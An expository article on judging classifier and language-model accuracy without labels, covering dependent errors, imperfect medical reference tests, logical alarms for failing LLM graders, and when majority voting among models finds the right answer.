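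With more than two classes, a classifier can mistake each class for several others. Jaffe and colleagues can still estimate how often each classifier is right on each class by treating one class at a time as "positive" and the rest as "negative". But they prove that the flag rates and pairwise covariances from these two-way splits don't generally determine how often a classifier confuses one particular class with another.

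### One classifier with three views

Steinhardt and Liang apply the same idea to a single classifier by splitting its input into three parts, or "views", that are independent given the label. The classifier must score the labels using each view separately, then add up the scores. If the same label scores highest on all three views, it is probably correct.

They estimate the average loss rather than the accuracy. The loss is a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Their method doesn't assume that the new data resemble the training data, and it works for any number of classes. As with the three programs, the classifier's scores must at least tend to favour the correct classes. Two views are not enough in general.

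In their experiment, they combined three separate images of the same handwritten digit into one, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of these combined images, dimmed the test images by various amounts, and accurately estimated the classifier's loss from 10,000 unlabeled test images.

They constructed these images to make the views independent, but views of ordinary images are unlikely to be independent. For example, people write the digit 4 in different ways, so seeing part of a 4 helps to predict the rest even if we already know it is a 4. Steinhardt and Liang's method can allow for such subtypes if the views contain enough information to tell them apart. They left open whether estimation is possible when views depend on each other in other ways.

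### How much real errors depend on each other

Suppose two blood tests detect the same protein, so they tend to fail on the same patients. Each is 80% accurate, and both are wrong on 15% of patients, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A third test is 90% accurate and independent of the other two. The two similar tests agree on 90% of patients, and each agrees with the third on 74%. From these agreement rates, the three-classifier formula estimates an accuracy of 94.7% for each of the similar tests and 76.8% for the third, so the best test appears to be the worst. Simulations of diagnostic tests have also found that two dependent tests look better than they are and an independent one looks worse.

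Platanios and colleagues measured the dependence between classifiers in NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "food". The classifiers use different clues, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it, and NELL's developers had worked hard to make the classifiers' errors independent. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers divided the share of phrases that both got wrong by the share that independence would predict. This ratio would be 1 for independent errors, but it differed from 1 by 8.2 on average.

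Differences between classes may explain part of this. In the example with three programs that miss most cancers, errors coincide about eight times as often as expected from the programs' overall error rates, even though they are independent within each class. So the simple formula's assumption was badly wrong for NELL, but conditional independence may have been closer to the truth.

The researchers tested the formula on 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases in each. Its estimates of the error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, which is a lot when many of the true error rates are below 10%. Some estimates were outside the 0% to 50% range that the method assumes.

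They then tried a method that allows dependent errors. Its unknowns are the error rate of each classifier and the joint error rate of each group of classifiers. With N classifiers, there are N more unknowns than agreement rates, so many solutions fit. The method picks the one in which errors are closest to independent. With four classifiers, this reduced the average error on NELL to 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. In a test on brain scans of people reading a story, the method's average error was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 points with four.

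These are good results, but the method's preference for independent errors is still an assumption. If program 3 were always right in the earlier example, the method would still estimate accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because a solution with fully independent errors fits the outputs.

People's errors also depend on each other. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to give probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. The average person was right about 62% of the time. If 100 such people made independent errors, their majority would be right on about 99% of claims. The actual majority was right on only about 70%, so many people must have been wrong about the same claims.

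Even so, an EM method based on conditional independence did much better than majority vote. Without using any labels, it estimated how each person tended to rate true and false claims, and it was right on about 83% of claims when each had at least 50 ratings. Correcting each person's ratings using 600 labelled claims worked about as well.

But the EM method was overconfident because it treated ratings based on overlapping evidence as independent, so its average confidence was higher than its accuracy. Stinson and colleagues corrected the confidences, but they needed a small set of labelled claims to do it. Assuming independence can be useful for combining answers even when the assumption is too inaccurate for estimating how often the combined answers are right.

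### One or two unreliable raters

People often compare a classifier with a doctor or another rater and treat the rater's labels as correct. Walter and Irwig warn that this biases the error rates, and they mention the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with junior students. The bias can be large. If a 90% accurate program and a 70% accurate doctor make independent errors, they agree on 66% of cases, so the program appears only 66% accurate.

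If we know how often the doctor is wrong about each class, we can correct for it. Suppose the doctor flags 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones, whatever the lesion looks like. A program gives some lesions a 30% chance of being malignant, and the doctor flags 41% of them. The share of these lesions that are malignant is then (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 30%, so the program's probability is right.

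If we don't know the doctor's error rates, we often can't even tell which classifier is best. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove this in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* for a rater whose error rates depend only on the true class. Even if we know the share of each class and have unlimited items with one noisy label each, the data determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common.

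For example, suppose we know that 20% of lesions are malignant. A quarter of all lesions are dark, and the doctor flags 40% of the dark ones and 20% of the others. Two scenarios fit these facts.

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant lesions the doctor flags | 85% | 45% |
| Benign lesions the doctor flags | 10% | 20% |
| Dark lesions that are malignant | 40% | 80% |
| Other lesions that are malignant | 13.3% | 0% |
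| Most accurate label for dark lesions | Benign | Malignant |

This problem disappears if the two classes are equally common. If the doctor is also better than chance, a lesion is more likely than not to be malignant exactly when the doctor flags lesions like it more often than average. In a simulation with equally common classes, Bakshi and Maity's method did as well as training on the correct labels once it had 2,500 examples. When one class made up 35% of items, it did worse than training on correct labels, even with large samples. They note that one can't tell from noisy labels alone whether the classes are equally common.

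For three or more equally common classes, their proof constructs a second world by rearranging three of the true labels. A rater who is usually right in the first world is usually wrong about those three classes in the second, so someone might reasonably reject the second world. But smaller changes to the error rates can also affect which label is best for items where two labels are almost equally likely.

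Hanada and Futami ask when unreliable raters' labels can show whether a program's probabilities are calibrated. They measure the average gap between the program's probability and the true share of positives among items with that probability. For one rater, they construct two scenarios in which the program's outputs and the rater's labels have the same distribution in both. The average gap is 12.5 percentage points in the scenario where the rater is right 80% of the time on each class, and about 15.6 points in the one where the rater is right 90% of the time on each class.

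The example with two raters does not use the program's probabilities. Each rater flags half of the items, and they agree on 62%. The raters' accuracies could be 80% and 70%, the reverse, or almost 100% and 62%.

Hanada and Futami describe two ways to resolve the ambiguity. Two raters are enough if we can use the program's probabilities to divide the items into two groups with different shares of positives. This is Hui and Walter's method, with high-scoring and low-scoring items in place of the two populations. The program doesn't have to be calibrated. Three raters are enough without the groups if each rater is informative.

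In both cases, the raters' errors must be conditionally independent, and at least one rater must be known to be better than chance. Among cases with the same true label, a rater's error rates also can't depend on the program's score. This may often be false, since a lesion that confuses the program may also confuse a doctor. Adding a third rater and treating the majority vote as the truth doesn't generally remove the bias.

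The researchers tested their correction on four tabular datasets with simulated raters whose errors followed these assumptions. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, before and after adjusting the program's probabilities within fixed ranges.

| Dataset | Original program | Adjusted to raters' average | Adjusted with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
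| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Adjusting the program to match the raters' average labels made calibration worse on three of the four datasets, while the correction greatly improved it on all four. A different kind of adjustment made calibration worse on MEPS even with the correction.

They also used labels that people had given to photographs of animals and vehicles, where the assumptions were not guaranteed to hold. Adjusting the program to match people's average answers reduced its calibration error against those answers from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but worsened its calibration against the dataset's reference labels. With the correction, calibration against the reference labels improved, and the corrected estimates of calibration error were close to those from the reference labels. This is encouraging, but telling animals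 from vehicles is much easier than diagnosing skin lesions, where difficult cases are more likely to mislead several raters at once.

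## What can be said about accuracy without assuming independent errors?

Even if nothing is known about how classifiers' errors are related, their answers rule out some combinations of accuracies. The hospital can work out every combination that some answer key would produce, rather than a single estimate. One of those answer keys is correct, so anything true of all the combinations must be true of the classifiers' actual accuracies.

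### Limits from disagreement

Suppose two programs label lesions benign or malignant and disagree on a share d of them. On those lesions, exactly one program is right. On the others, both are right or both are wrong. If both are right on a share c of all lesions, their accuracies add up to

a₁ + a₂ = d + 2c.

Since c is between 0 and 1 − d,

d ≤ a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 − d.

The lesions on which the programs agree add the same amount to both accuracies, so any difference comes from the disagreements:

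|a₁ − a₂| ≤ d.

Programs 1 and 2 in the previous section agree on 74% of lesions, so their disagreement rate d is 0.26. Their average accuracy is between 13% and 87%, and their accuracies are at most 26 percentage points apart. If the hospital learned that program 1 was 95% accurate, program 2's accuracy would have to be between 69% and 79%. The disagreement rate can't narrow these limits further, because each pair of accuracies within them is possible under some answer key.

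With more than two labels, both programs can be wrong when they disagree, so the lower limit on the sum no longer holds. The other two limits still hold.

When three programs are not unanimous, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens on a share u of lesions, their accuracies add up to at most 3 − u. The three programs in the previous section are not unanimous on 49% of lesions, so their average accuracy is at most 2.51/3, or 83.7%, and at least one program is at or below that figure. Programs 2 and 3 give a tighter limit. They disagree on 38% of lesions, so at least one of them is at or below 81%.

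The next table includes the two worlds from the previous section and two more that fit the same outputs.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Program 3 always right | 66% | 62% | 100% | 76% |
| Majority always right | 89% | 85% | 77% | 83.7% |
| Majority always wrong | 11% | 15% | 23% | 16.3% |

The classifiers' average accuracy can't exceed the average share of votes that the most popular label receives, because an item can't have more right answers than its most popular label has votes. This limit holds for any number of classifiers and labels, and the average reaches it when the most popular label is always right.

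### Counting the possible evaluations

Corrada-Emmanuel develops this kind of reasoning into a "logic of unsupervised evaluation", an early version of which appeared in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023). The logic uses whole-number counts from a finite test, so its conclusions are about the items the classifiers judged and involve no sampling error.

Suppose a program labels ten lesions, four as malignant and six as benign. An evaluation consists of three unknown numbers: how many lesions are malignant, how many of those the program got right, and how many benign ones it got right. Before anyone sees the program's answers, 286 evaluations are possible. Once its answers are known, it can't have more than four correct "malignant" answers or six correct "benign" ones, which leaves 210 evaluations.

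The next step uses what Corrada-Emmanuel calls an axiom, an equation that holds for every classifier and every answer key:

malignant lesions = correct "malignant" answers + wrong "benign" answers.

For example, suppose three of the program's "malignant" answers and one of its "benign" answers are correct. The other five "benign" answers are wrong, so there must be 3 + 5 = 8 malignant lesions. An evaluation with the same correct answers but seven malignant lesions is impossible. The axiom leaves 35 possible evaluations.

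Those 35 still include every accuracy from 0% to 100%. We can narrow that range only when several programs judge the same lesions, because one answer key must apply to all of them.

### An alarm for failing graders

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, use this fact to prove that at least one classifier misses a required standard. They apply the method to three language models that graded 281 answers a fourth model, PaLM 2, gave to arithmetic problems. The standard requires each grader to correctly grade more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones.

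Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could have identified more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as correct, so it could have identified more than half of the correct answers only if there were fewer than 94, which would mean more than 187 were incorrect. The number of incorrect answers can't be both below 54 and above 187, so at least one of these graders mislabeled at least half of the correct answers or at least half of the incorrect ones.

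The dataset also has an answer key, with 237 incorrect answers and 44 correct ones, so we can check the result.

| Grader | Incorrect answers needed to pass | Incorrect answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku | At least 12 | 136 of 237 (57%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Mistral Large | At most 53 | 26 of 237 (11%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At least 188 | 211 of 237 (89%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |

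Mistral and GPT-4 both failed, though GPT-4 failed only narrowly. The alarm can't show that both failed, because each could have passed under some answer key. Whether it goes off also depends on which graders are compared. If only Claude and Mistral had graded the answers, there would have been no alarm, because both could have passed if the number of incorrect answers were anywhere from 12 to 53. Mistral actually missed 211 incorrect answers.

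Outside knowledge can make another grader unnecessary. For example, someone who knew that PaLM 2 got at least a fifth of the problems wrong could have proved from Mistral's total of 27 alone that Mistral failed.

The alarm uses only each grader's totals, which can hide disagreements. Two programs that each flag half of the lesions have the same totals even if they give opposite answers on every lesion. Corrada-Emmanuel also gives axioms for item-by-item comparisons, which would detect such disagreements.

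### Why there is no all-clear

No version of this method can prove that every classifier meets a standard. The proof would have to rule out every answer key under which some classifier fails, and there is always a possible key under which the first classifier gets every item wrong.

The method also can't raise an alarm when all the classifiers agree, which matters because errors often occur where answers look most reliable. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how consistently models from two families answered financial questions under ten kinds of variation. Of the incorrect answers, 60% had high consistency scores (at least 0.8). Zhang measured each model's consistency with itself, but several models that share a mistake would cause the same problem.

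An alarm also rests on the assumption that every item has a correct answer. If some questions have no right answer, the alarm may be a sign of a bad test. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts' judgments should report the highest accuracy those experts could have, given how often they disagree. For example, if two experts disagree on 20% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

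### A demonstration that fails a recount

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) extends the alarm to three labels, using 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, where graders decide which of two language models gave the better reply or call it a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the combined judgment of the benchmark's authors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* claims that the two graders' totals prove that at least one grader was 50% accurate or worse on at least one label. According to the longer paper, any required accuracy above 46% would trigger the alarm.

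Both claims are false under one possible answer key, in which the first model was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 15, and 4 were ties.

| | First model better (6) | Second model better (15) | Tie (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors' correct answers | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4's correct answers | 4 | 15 | 3 |

This key fits both graders' totals and even their item-by-item agreements and disagreements. If it were correct, both graders would be right at least two thirds of the time on every label, so the alarm shouldn't go off when the requirement is 50%.

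Both graders did fall below 50% on at least one label when measured against the votes of human experts. GPT-4, for example, recognised only one of seven ties. So the claim about the graders was true, but their answers alone didn't prove it. The mistake doesn't affect the two-label example, where the counts rule out every answer key.

The method now has a software library, NTQR. According to its documentation, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, calculating every possible evaluation is impractical, but linear programming can check an alarm in less than a second. Linear programming is a standard way to check whether any numbers satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, so the program doesn't have to list every evaluation.

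### An imperfect reference test

The range of possible accuracies narrows when we know something about one rater's errors. Suppose a program agrees with a doctor on 90% of lesions, and the doctor is right on 90% of them. Correcting the doctor's labels would change 10% of them, so the program's agreement with the labels would rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. Its accuracy is therefore between 80% and 100%.

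A program's accuracy can differ from its agreement with a reference by at most the reference's error rate, so a poor reference leaves a wide range of possible accuracies. If the doctor is only 70% accurate and agrees with the program on 66% of lesions, the program's accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible ranges for a medical test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it flags) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). The method requires the reference test's error rates, or limits on them, but makes no assumption about how the two tests' errors are related.

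One application is to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 460 people with recent symptoms took both the rapid test and a laboratory PCR test.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid test positive | 99 | 5 |
| Rapid test negative | 18 | 338 |

The rapid test flagged 99 of the 117 people with a positive PCR result, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. But PCR misses some infections. Based on earlier studies, Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. If so, 130 people were infected (117/0.9), and PCR missed 13 of them.

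Those 13 are among the people with negative PCR results, only five of whom had a positive rapid test. The rapid test therefore caught between 0 and 5 of the 13, and its true sensitivity was between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76% to 80%. The apparent sensitivity is above this entire range. If we know only that PCR finds between 80% and 90% of infections, the range widens to 68% to 80%.

Researchers often correct for an imperfect reference by assuming conditional independence. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three such methods, which give a single figure if the reference's error rates are known. Under this assumption, BinaxNOW's true sensitivity would be 84.6%, the same as its apparent sensitivity. But the rapid test would then have detected about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, and only five people tested positive on the rapid test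 and negative on PCR. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the data fit dependent errors better.

The two tests are also likely to miss the same infections. PCR often misses an infection because the swab picked up no virus, and a second swab from the same place may well have the same problem. Obradović therefore also assumes that when PCR misses an infection, the rapid test is at least as likely to miss it as to catch it. This doesn't change the range above, but in another study's 877 people without symptoms, it lowers the upper limit on sensitivity from 71% to 67% and leaves the lower limit at 62%.

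Varying the reference's assumed error rates gives a range of possible accuracies, but the range can miss the true accuracy if the analysis still assumes independent errors. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of a program that reads head scans for signs of stroke, recalculates the program's accuracy for several possible sensitivities and specificities of the radiologists' consensus. It assumes that the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the program's. If both tend to miss the same faint strokes, the program's true sensitivity could be below the entire range.

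### Are the ranges too wide to use?

This approach often gives ranges too wide to help anyone decide what to do. For the hospital's three programs, each accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the hospital assumes that all three are better than chance, each accuracy could be anything from just above 50% to 100%, so the hospital still can't tell which program is most accurate.

The ranges also treat absurd possibilities the same as likely ones. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026), which calculates ranges of scores from incomplete counts, notes that "Compatible extremes need not be probable." For example, a hospital with three reputable programs has good reason to doubt that the majority is wrong every time the programs disagree, but the ranges still include that possibility.

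Defenders of the approach can reply that a wide range shows how much a precise estimate depends on its assumptions. If the hospital estimates that program 1 is 90% accurate, nearly all of that precision comes from assuming independent errors. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) calculates accuracies from counts but still assumes independent errors. For BinaxNOW, the range is only four points wide once the reference's error rates are known, so an assumption about dependence can't change the estimate much. Obradović argues that when the range is wide, researchers may have to accept the ambiguity, because narrowing it would require a better reference or assumptions that may be false.

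A range can also be enough for a decision if it lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The FDA required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for emergency authorisation. BinaxNOW's apparent sensitivity met this requirement, but its true sensitivity reaches 80% only at the very top of the range. If the requirement had been a true sensitivity of 85%, every value in the range would have fallen short, ignoring sampling error.

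When the range includes the threshold, a decision-maker could assign a probability to each possible accuracy and choose the action with the best expected result. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* points out that the decision-maker may lack the knowledge needed to assign those probabilities. A hospital that has seen many similar programs tested against biopsies might have good grounds for its probabilities. If it has only the three programs' answers, the probabilities would be another untested assumption.

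## When does majority voting among language models find the right answer?

A majority vote can combine many answers from one language model or answers from many models. Taking more samples from one model shows which answer it gives most often. Adding models can cancel out mistakes that the models don't share, but neither approach helps if the most common answer is wrong.

### Many samples from one model

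Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers one yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and a second one correctly 40% of the time. The table gives the probability that most of its answers to each question are correct.

| Samples | First question | Second question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
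| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If 70% of a test's questions are like the first and 30% are like the second, a single sample is right 54% of the time and a vote of 25 samples is right 64%. Adding more samples can't raise the vote's accuracy above 70%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that a vote on a yes/no question is wrong as

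B + (1 − 2B) × V.

B is 1 if the model's most frequent answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the majority answer in a sample differs from the model's most frequent answer. V shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, leaving only B. Wang and colleagues point out that B generally can't be identified without outside information, because a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time looks as reliable as a right one.

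When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than each wrong one to win the vote. If a model solves a maths problem 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of different numbers, a vote over many of its answers will almost always be right. On a yes/no question, 30% would not be enough, because every mistake is a vote for the same wrong answer.

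This may partly explain the poor results in Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open-weight models each yes/no or true/false question 25 times. On 100 factual questions, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and another's from 74.8% to 77.0%, but changed the other three by at most 0.1 points. On 35 expert-level questions, voting made three of the five models less accurate. Sampling more randomly didn't help much, because it changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

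The researchers describe two-option questions as the most favourable setting for voting. That seems doubtful, since wrong answers to such questions can't scatter.

### Votes from different models

Suppose every model is 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the number of models grows. If all the models instead share a misconception about 10% of the questions, and their errors on the rest are independent, the vote's accuracy approaches only 90%, because adding models doesn't correct an error they all make.

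| Models | Independent errors | Shared misconception on 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

With the shared misconception, going from three models to nine adds only three points, and no further model can add more than 0.1.

Real panels have a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

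9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. This number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which limits any method of choosing among their answers to 94.9% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item.

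But different models can still be more useful than repeated samples from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one strong model gave to each question. On all seven benchmarks, choosing the answer that other models supported was more accurate than choosing the model's own most common answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gains to the lower correlation between different models' errors. The largest gain probably amounts to six questions, because the scores on that benchmark are consistent with a test of only 30 questions.

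Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled 125 votes per question from their five models, and no voting method consistently improved accuracy. On 100 questions about events that happened after the models were trained, every method did about as well as chance. No voting method could have done much better if none of the models knew anything about those events.

### How alike are the mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the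 same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for these connections. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

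The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if they were independent. Take two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and always fully confident. They should both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is 0.28. (The observed agreement requires no labels, but the expected agreement does.)

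These measurements don't show why the models agree. Some questions have one especially plausible wrong answer that even models with nothing in common would choose. An answer key can also be wrong, in which case good models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. As models improve, such questions probably make up more of their remaining "errors", which could account for some of the trend.

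Shared training doesn't fully explain why models agree on a question, though. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, with a chance-corrected agreement as high as 0.35.

### Models that judge other models

When evaluators use one model's answers to mark another's, the difference between the second model's marked accuracy and its true accuracy is

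share where both are wrong in the same way − share where only the judge is wrong.

Suppose the judge is 90% accurate and the other model is 60% accurate. Both are wrong on 8% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge wrongly accepts 4.8% of the answers and wrongly rejects 2%, so the model scores 62.8%. Now suppose a better model is 95% accurate and is wrong together with the judge on 4% of questions. If they again give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge wrongly accepts 2.4% and wrongly rejects 6%, so this model scores only 91.4%.

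Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

The same thing happens when a judge marks free-text answers without an answer key. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

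Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation would reduce it to 4.2%.

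Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read 15 models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also found a way to prove, without labels, that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and the method certified at least 11% without labels. But it can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training a model to be consistent can therefore make its errors harder to find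 without making them less common.

### Learning which models to trust

*Beyond Majority Voting* estimates how much weight to give each model from its answers to many unlabelled questions. It first shuffles each question's options at random, so the correct answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. A model is then equally accurate whichever letter is correct, as long as the order of the options doesn't affect its choice. Shuffling therefore ensures the equally common classes and symmetric errors that some methods in earlier sections had to assume. The drawback is that a model's "yes" and "no" answers get the same weight, even if one is more reliable.

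If we knew that a model had accuracy x on questions with K options, and the models' errors were independent given the correct answer, the best weight for its vote would be

ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x)).

With two options, a 90% accurate model gets a weight of 2.20 and a 60% accurate model gets 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones. If all the models are equally accurate, ordinary majority vote is the best rule.

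To estimate the models' accuracies without labels, the researchers count how often each pair of models gives each combination of answers. They call these counts second-order information. One method assumes that no model is worse than chance and finds the accuracies that best reproduce the counts. It resembles the method of grading three classifiers by their agreement rates.

Their other approach adapts the surprisingly popular rule. The ordinary rule uses the counts and the models' answers to predict how many votes each option will get, then picks the option whose votes most exceed the prediction. The inverse rule calculates the prediction as if each model had given a different answer from the one it gave.

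With two options, both rules are weighted votes. For each pair of models, let c be twice their agreement rate minus 1. A model's weight is

- 1 − (its average c with the other models) under the ordinary rule
- 1 + (its average c with the other models) under the inverse rule.

The ordinary rule therefore gives less weight to models that agree with the others, and the inverse rule gives them more. When errors are independent, the models that agree most with the others are the most accurate, so the ordinary rule gives more weight to the less accurate ones.

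In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess at random. The two good models always agree with each other, and each agrees with a guesser half the time, so their average c is 1/3. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The ordinary rule then picks the wrong answer, because it gives the good models a weight of 2/3 each and the guessers 1 each. The inverse rule gives the good models 4/3 each and picks the right answer. Over all possible votes, the ordinary rule is right 75% of the time, majority vote 87.5% and the inverse rule 100%.

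But models can also agree because they share errors. Suppose three of four models are copies and the fourth is independent. The ordinary rule gives the three copies the same total weight as the fourth model, which is sensible because they provide only one model's evidence. The inverse rule gives the copies more than three times the fourth model's weight. The models' answers alone don't show whether agreement comes from accuracy or from copying.

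The paper proves that, when the models' errors are independent, the correct answer's expected margin is at least as large under the inverse rule as under majority vote, which in turn gives at least as large a margin as the ordinary rule. A larger expected margin doesn't necessarily make a rule more accurate. If all the models are equally accurate, the three rules always choose the same answer on two-option questions, even though their margins differ.

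### Results on three datasets

The researchers tested these methods on UltraFeedback (choosing the better of two chatbot replies), MMLU (four-option exam questions) and data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. On the ARMMAN data, the models predicted whether a mother would listen to her next recorded health message for at least ten seconds. The table gives the accuracy of four models from different companies.

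| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Estimated optimal weights | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The new methods beat majority vote on all three datasets by small but statistically significant margins. On MMLU, the best single model did better than any of the combinations, but identifying that model requires labels.

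The gains were larger when some of the models were weak. The largest was on the ARMMAN data, where estimated weights raised accuracy from 70.1% to 84.3%. But the same method scored exactly 84.30% in all four combinations that included GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, regardless of the other models. It was probably following one good model, most likely Phi-4. This is still useful, since the method found that model without labels.

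Weighting the models' votes improved on majority vote by more when several models shared a mistake, but accuracy stayed very low. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17.2% of the time. Voting with estimated weights was right 24.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The ordinary surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority vote in all 16 line-ups on MMLU and in 12 of 16 on ARMMAN, as the theory predicts, but it did better in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback. In theory, the ordinary and inverse rules should choose opposite answers when four models split two against two, so majority vote's accuracy should be about halfway between theirs. This was true in the researchers' simulation. But with one UltraFeedback line-up, the two rules scored 70.75% and 70.78%, and majority vote scored only 68.01%.

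This is probably because some models tend to choose the option in a particular position. GPT-3.5, which was in that group, chose option A for 76% of the ARMMAN cases, and the researchers also saw position bias on UltraFeedback. Both rules partly correct this bias by subtracting the votes that an option usually gets.

### Can models predict what other models will answer?

*Beyond Majority Voting* uses correlations averaged over many questions, while the original surprisingly popular rule uses people's predictions of how others will answer each question. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may also know that most people will say Philadelphia. Average correlations can show which models to trust in general, but not which questions, like this one, have a popular wrong answer.

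Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had models estimate, for each question, what percentage of language models would answer "yes". The models predicted the votes well, but the surprisingly popular rule didn't reliably beat majority vote. On the 100 factual questions, its accuracy was within about two points of majority vote's for all five models.

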